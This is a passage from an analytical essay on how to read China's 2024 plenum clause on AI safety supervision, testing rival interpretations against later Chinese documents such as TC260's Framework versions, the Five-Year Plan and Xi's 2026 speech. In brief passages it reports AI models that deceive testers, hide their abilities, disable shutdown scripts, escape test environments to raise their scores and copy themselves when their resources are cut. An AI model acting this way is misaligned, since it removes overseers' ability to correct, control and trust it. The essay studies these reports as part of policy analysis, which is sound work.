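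### Evidence that would separate the readings

The middle view is weak because it fits nearly anything that could happen next. It is worth holding only if it predicts something that the frontier-risk and control readings do not. The table lists what each view predicts.

| | Frontier-risk reading | Control reading | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems under the rules | the most capable models, including unreleased ones | services open to the public | different systems for different ministries |
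| Authors of the rules | a body with expertise in advanced models | the CAC and TC260 | several ministries, each in its own field |
| Purpose of the tests | to find help with weapons, deception, or resistance to human control | to find banned content, data leaks and weak networks | varies by field |
| Use of the clause by officials | to justify work on catastrophic risk | to justify work on cybersecurity and ideology | to justify whatever their ministry regulates |

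The last row is the easiest to check. Wang's article fits the control reading and the middle view equally well, since he was a CAC official citing the clause for the CAC's work. If transport officials cited the clause for driverless cars and health officials cited it for diagnostic software, the middle view would become more plausible relative to both of its rivals. The control reading would become more plausible if only the CAC ever cited the clause.

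Binding tests of unreleased models would be the best evidence for the frontier-risk reading, because neither content control nor data protection requires them. A long list of risks that includes loss of control would be much weaker evidence unless developers had to hold back models that failed on that risk, because such a list can support many readings.

A document from 2025 or later may record a new worry rather than explain what the leaders meant in 2024, because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 changed their view of China's position. ChinaTalk found Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 "much more specific" than the clause. Those remarks fit both the frontier-risk reading, in which the leaders were finally spelling out what they had meant, and the middle view, in which they were starting to give the heading specific content. The drafts that the leadership circulated in May 2024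 would be better evidence, particularly if one contained a narrower phrase that the drafters later removed, but the Party has not published them.

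## Which reading do later official documents support?

On 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the resolution came out, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which lists many AI risks and measures to deal with them. TC260 was almost certainly drafting it that summer, so it is the best of the later documents for judging what Chinese officials meant by AI *anquan* when the Central Committee adopted the clause. Leaders and regulators wrote much more explicitly about extreme risks in 2025 and 2026, but by then they had seen DeepSeek's success and far more capable systems.

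### Version 1.0 of the Framework

Version 1.0 contains support for every reading of the clause. TC260 warns that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", which is the concern behind the control reading. It also warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The last risk it lists is that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A passage on "certain countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software supports the technological sovereignty reading.

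The countermeasures show TC260's priorities better than the list of risks does. Against weapons, the committee proposes that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training and trace who ends up using their systems. Against politically harmful content and fakes, it proposes labels, tracing of sources and better detection technology. Loss of control is one of three "ethical risks", and the technical measures for that group are filtering out discrimination and equipping AI in key sectors with emergency controls. Neither would do much about a model that copies itself to other computers. In the guidelines, TC260 also tells users in key sectors to keep AI under human control. So in September 2024 the committee had plans for misuse, but it had done little more about an AI takeover than list it as a risk.

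One proposal in TC260's Framework goes beyond what content control requires. TC260 wants the state to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and to require safety protection from the design stage onwards. Such a threshold would cover the powerful in-house models that the 2023 chatbot rules leave out. But the Framework isn't binding, and the proposal also covers systems in "specific industries and sectors", which could mean banks or hospitals.

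TC260 wrote that it had drawn up the Framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and did not mention the plenum. The link between the Framework and the clause therefore comes from outside analysts such as the China Media Project. They may still be right, because the project also traces the idea of a supervision system to the Initiative, which would give the clause and the Framework a common origin. But the omission is a little odd, since a committee building a system the Party leadership had just ordered would normally have said so.

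### The April 2025 Politburo session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" for AI. Xi called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response.

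In article 51, the Central Committee prescribed such tools for biological risks and emergencies, but not for AI. Nine months later, Xi asked for them for AI too. Of the later evidence, this best supports Sheehan's argument from placement, that the leadership sees AI as a possible source of public disasters.

The session is weaker evidence that Xi had frontier AI in mind. Concordia AI notes that the official summary avoids mentioning generative AI or AGI, and that the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision rather than large language models. ChinaTalk makes the best case for a connection, suggesting that Xi's words echo papers that a new Chinese AI safety association handed out in Paris that February. Those papers proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xi's staff could have borrowed the idea from them, but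 they could equally have taken it from ordinary Chinese emergency management, where early warning is a standard term.

The session also came too late to be good evidence about July 2024. ChinaTalk explains that study sessions can take more than three months to prepare and are usually meant to settle and broadcast the leader's view of a subject. Preparation for the April session may therefore have begun in January, when DeepSeek's success made AI urgent for the leadership. Xi may have been announcing a view he had only recently formed.

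### What officials did with Xi's tools

In September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines on emergency response for AI companies, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises. The guidelines divide incidents into three types (harmful or illegal content, data security failures, and cyberattacks on AI systems) and four levels of severity. The most severe level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and the second includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, suspend a service if necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators.

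The guidelines also help interpret the CAC director's August 2024 interview about the plenum, in which he promised emergency response standards without saying which emergencies they would cover. The standard published 13 months later gives mass misinformation as its gravest example. TC260 does mention models that share hacking techniques, but Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control or to other dangerous misuse. This is good evidence for the control reading, because officials could have used an emergency standard to address catastrophes but used it for the CAC's usual concerns. Concordia AI adds that the reporting channels could later serve for frontier risks, which is true but doesn't change their original purpose.

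The legislature then revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and enhance risk monitoring, evaluation and "safety/security oversight". No other legislation since the plenum comes as close to the clause's wording. But the article has almost no practical effect. It is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, imposes no new duties on developers, and mentions no specific AI risk.

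The state is to "enhance" oversight, whereas the Central Committee had promised to "establish" a system. If legislators thought they were carrying out the Central Committee's clause, this wording suggests they regarded the existing rules as the start of that system.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is a better test than Article 20. It covers 2026 to 2030, which includes the 2029 deadline for the plenum's reforms. If the leadership had wanted a new system against catastrophic AI risks, this was the obvious place to order one. Concordia AI went through all 30 mentions of AI in the Plan. The Plan repeats Xi's tools almost word for word, now as part of managing risk over the "full AI lifecycle", and calls for strengthening algorithm registration and security assessments, which the CAC already ran. The only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, though it also mentions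 AI's effect on jobs in several places. The study guide's 2024 list of risks also included jobs and privacy.

The Plan gives three examples of risks, all of them old concerns. Concordia AI thinks it sensible for a five-year document to concentrate on institutions rather than particular risks, which would explain a Plan with no examples but not the choice of these three. The planners were also thinking about much more advanced AI, since the Plan calls for "exploring pathways" to AGI, but they treat it as something to develop and not as a danger. The Plan therefore favours the control reading, especially the versions concerned with content and data.

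### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a passage that MIRI quotes, and for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These tools are the same as in April 2025, but their purpose changed from making AI "safe, reliable and controllable", the old formula, to preventing misuse and ensuring that AI is "always under human control".

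With this change, the same tools had served three purposes in fifteen months. Xi first linked them to an ambiguous slogan, the planners then linked them to deepfakes and privacy, and Xi finally linked them to loss of control. Algorithm registration is just as flexible, since officials can use a registry to find apps that spread rumours or companies whose models might help someone make a pathogen. Knowing only that officials built a registry or an early warning system therefore doesn't show which reading is right.

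The speech clearly supports the view that Xi takes frontier AI risk seriously, at least by 2026, but it was also a diplomatic occasion. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. In 2024, Chinese officials talked about human control mainly to foreigners, and the speech on its own would fit that pattern.

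By 2026, though, Chinese officials were using the same language at home. At the legislature's annual session in March, the industry minister said he would "especially emphasize" safety and that AI must stay under people's control, according to Concordia AI. China's premier had also said at the previous year's conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The idea had spread from diplomacy into ordinary ministerial speech, so it is harder to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

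### Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Framework

TC260 has published a new version of the Framework each September, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, includes measures for each stage of a system's life, such as being able to return to an earlier version of a model during development and checking outside tools before deployment.

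Version 2.0 also treats extreme risks in more depth. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a new warning that terrorists could get knowledge of weapons from AI systems that look up documents as they answer. TC260 also added a proposal for loss of control, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote one of the expert commentaries on the document, considered the attention to existential risks one of its most important changes.

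TC260 lists nearly thirty risks without ranking them, but Sheehan and Singer expect content to come first. The order in which officials turned the Framework into standards supports this expectation. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan of the standards it would need, and those finished by that autumn included rules for labelling AI-generated content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, also final by 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. TC260 has described extreme risks in a non-binding document but has been much slower to include them in standards that companies have to follow.

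TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more explicit. The committee's position had changed considerably in the two years since version 1.0.

In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In 2026 it added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). In 2024 it had listed loss of control last among the ethical risks and placed it "in the future". It now lists loss of control among the defects of present-day models, which may seize system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports, such as models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 says AI already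 shows signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether its development might outpace human foresight and control.

TC260 also made "preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's five principles, using Xi's sentence from July almost unchanged. The Framework calls for research towards shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. No earlier Chinese regulatory document uses language as close to that of AI safety researchers.

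The older concerns remain. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), warns about models that produce illegal information, and accuses some countries of using export controls to block supplies. State media coverage of version 3.0 described tools that suit either reading: safety testing, recognition of AI-generated content, and the ability to trace outputs. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio network CNR, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC data and technology centre says China still lacks the regular professional testing it needs for polluted training data, backdoors (hidden access points) in open-source components, and the strength of models' guardrails. Of these, only guardrail testing would matter much to someone worried about an AI that escapes control.

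Version 3.0 is not binding either. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow in managing the risks of AI products. Wen thinks the main new feature is its attention to agents, whose actions in software now affect the physical world. That could justify supervising AI well beyond chatbots. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the release, again traces the series to the Global AI Governance Initiative, not to the plenum.

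### The CAC and the Ministry of State Security in September 2026

According to Concordia AI, by 10 September 2026 the CAC itself had warned about loss of control and about risks from combining AI with biology. Much of the case for the control reading rests on how the CAC has acted in the past, but by then its view of AI risk had widened.

The warning is weaker evidence of the CAC's concerns in 2024. When the agency's director explained the plenum that August, none of his reported examples of misuse resembled either risk. Unless he left out his agency's main concern, the CAC began to focus on these risks later.

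Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the same month. He described six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). That risk is the control reading's main concern, and here a Chinese minister raises it rather than a foreign critic. In April 2025, Chen had already argued in the Party's main theoretical journal that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and the balance of power between states.

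He also called for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission had similarly promised to speed up work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. Two years after the Central Committee told officials to establish an AI safety supervision system, the minister and the commission were both still treating it as something to be built.

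### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In August 2024, Sheehan suggested watching whether the government would create or strengthen institutions that test frontier models. An institution of roughly this kind soon appeared. Leading Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its leaders include two of the worried scientists, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan.

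In the spring of 2025, though, ChinaTalk described the Association as mostly a forum for talking to foreigners. ChinaTalk's writer thought that, apart from the Association, the clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". Geopolitechs expected even the Association's diplomatic role to pass to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in July 2025. That seems to have been right, because TC260 names the new organization and does not mention the Association in the Framework's 2026 principle on international cooperation.

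Other Chinese institutions did begin to test for frontier risks. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models in scenarios where a model might try to copy itself, such as when its operators were reducing its resources, and found that over half tended towards uncontrolled replication. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated think tank, whose researchers thought loss of control unlikely in the near term, still tested coding models for misuse and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

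Sheehan's indicator is therefore about half met. China has people who can test for these risks and a body that represents them abroad, but the Association was not set up as a national testing institute, and Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind American work. This gives the frontier-risk reading some support, though less than if the initiative had clearly come from the Party leadership. The Association's roots among the worried scientists suggest that the scientists took the opportunity themselves.

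### A national AI law

A national AI law could have settled which reading was correct, since legislators would have had to define which systems it covered and why. China had not passed one by autumn 2026. The 2025 legislative plans did not indicate that one was urgent, and in March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. Concordia AI expected officials to keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on drafts by experts.

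The best known of these is the model law from a group of scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who released its third version in March 2025. They propose licences for high-risk uses of AI and protection for employees who report serious dangers, but their draft has no official status.

Without a law, China also has no binding tests of unreleased models, which would be the best evidence for the frontier-risk reading. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, some of whom wrote the two main drafts, noted that the existing rules exempt research and the open release of models. They wanted more caution with frontier models because of possible "extreme risks". A year after the plenum, they presented this as a change China should make, not one it had already decided on.

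### Reading 2024 through later texts

The table lists the main documents. TC260 says that the Framework implements the Global AI Governance Initiative. Concordia AI's accounts of the Politburo session, the guidelines, Article 20 and the Plan do not mention that any of them cites the clause.

| Document | Risks named | Tools | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | content, weapons, supply cut-offs, future loss of control | registration, labels, emergency plans | both |
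| Politburo session, April 2025 | "unprecedented" risks, none specified | monitoring, early warning, emergency response | public disasters, not clearly frontier AI |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | nearly thirty, with more on weapons and loss of control | risk grading, circuit breakers | both, with more weight on frontier risk |
| Emergency guidelines, September 2025 | content, data, cyberattacks | severity levels, reporting | control |
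| Article 20, October 2025 | none | monitoring, evaluation, oversight | neither |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | registration, assessments, early warning | control |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | loss of control, misuse | same as in April 2025 | frontier risk |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | loss of control, self-improvement, cyberattacks, content | testing, content recognition, tracing | frontier risk, though the tools fit both |

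The later documents show a real and growing concern about frontier AI risk, but they don't establish that the clause was its first sign. A later text is evidence of what the drafters intended only if it is more likely under one reading than the other. Even if the drafters had thought only about content and data, Chinese officials would still have read reports in 2025 and 2026 of models that deceived their testers and resisted being switched off, and would still have written about them. TC260 explains version 3.0 by the past year's changes in the technology. The most striking passages in the recent documents are therefore the least useful for interpreting the clause.

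The omissions in later documents are stronger evidence against the frontier-risk reading than Xi's speech is for it. If the drafters had wanted the clause to cover catastrophic risks, the officials who carried it out should have mentioned such risks in the documents that set tasks for ministries and companies, and they mostly didn't. The emergency guidelines and the Five-Year Plan came out when loss of control over AI was already a familiar subject in Beijing, but both leave it out. Lower officials may, however, have misunderstood the leadership or fallen back on work they knew how to do. The argument also assumes that they were carrying out the clause, which none of these documents establishes.

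The documents nearest to the plenum still give the frontier-risk reading some support. Version 1.0, published only weeks after the resolution, already covered loss of control and biological weapons, and later versions expanded on them. So at least one official body, TC260, considered these risks part of AI *anquan* in 2024, but it also included ideological security and foreign supply cut-offs.

The evidence since 2024 perhaps best supports the view that the Central Committee left a broad heading for ministries to fill in. The Ministry of State Security wrote about the regime, the industry minister about human control, the planners about jobs and deepfakes, and the CAC first about content and, two years later, about loss of control. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, one speaker says that AI safety has "risen much higher on the agenda" in Beijing but that the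 government hasn't made up its mind about it. If the government was still undecided in 2026, the leadership probably had no settled view of frontier AI risk when it adopted the clause.
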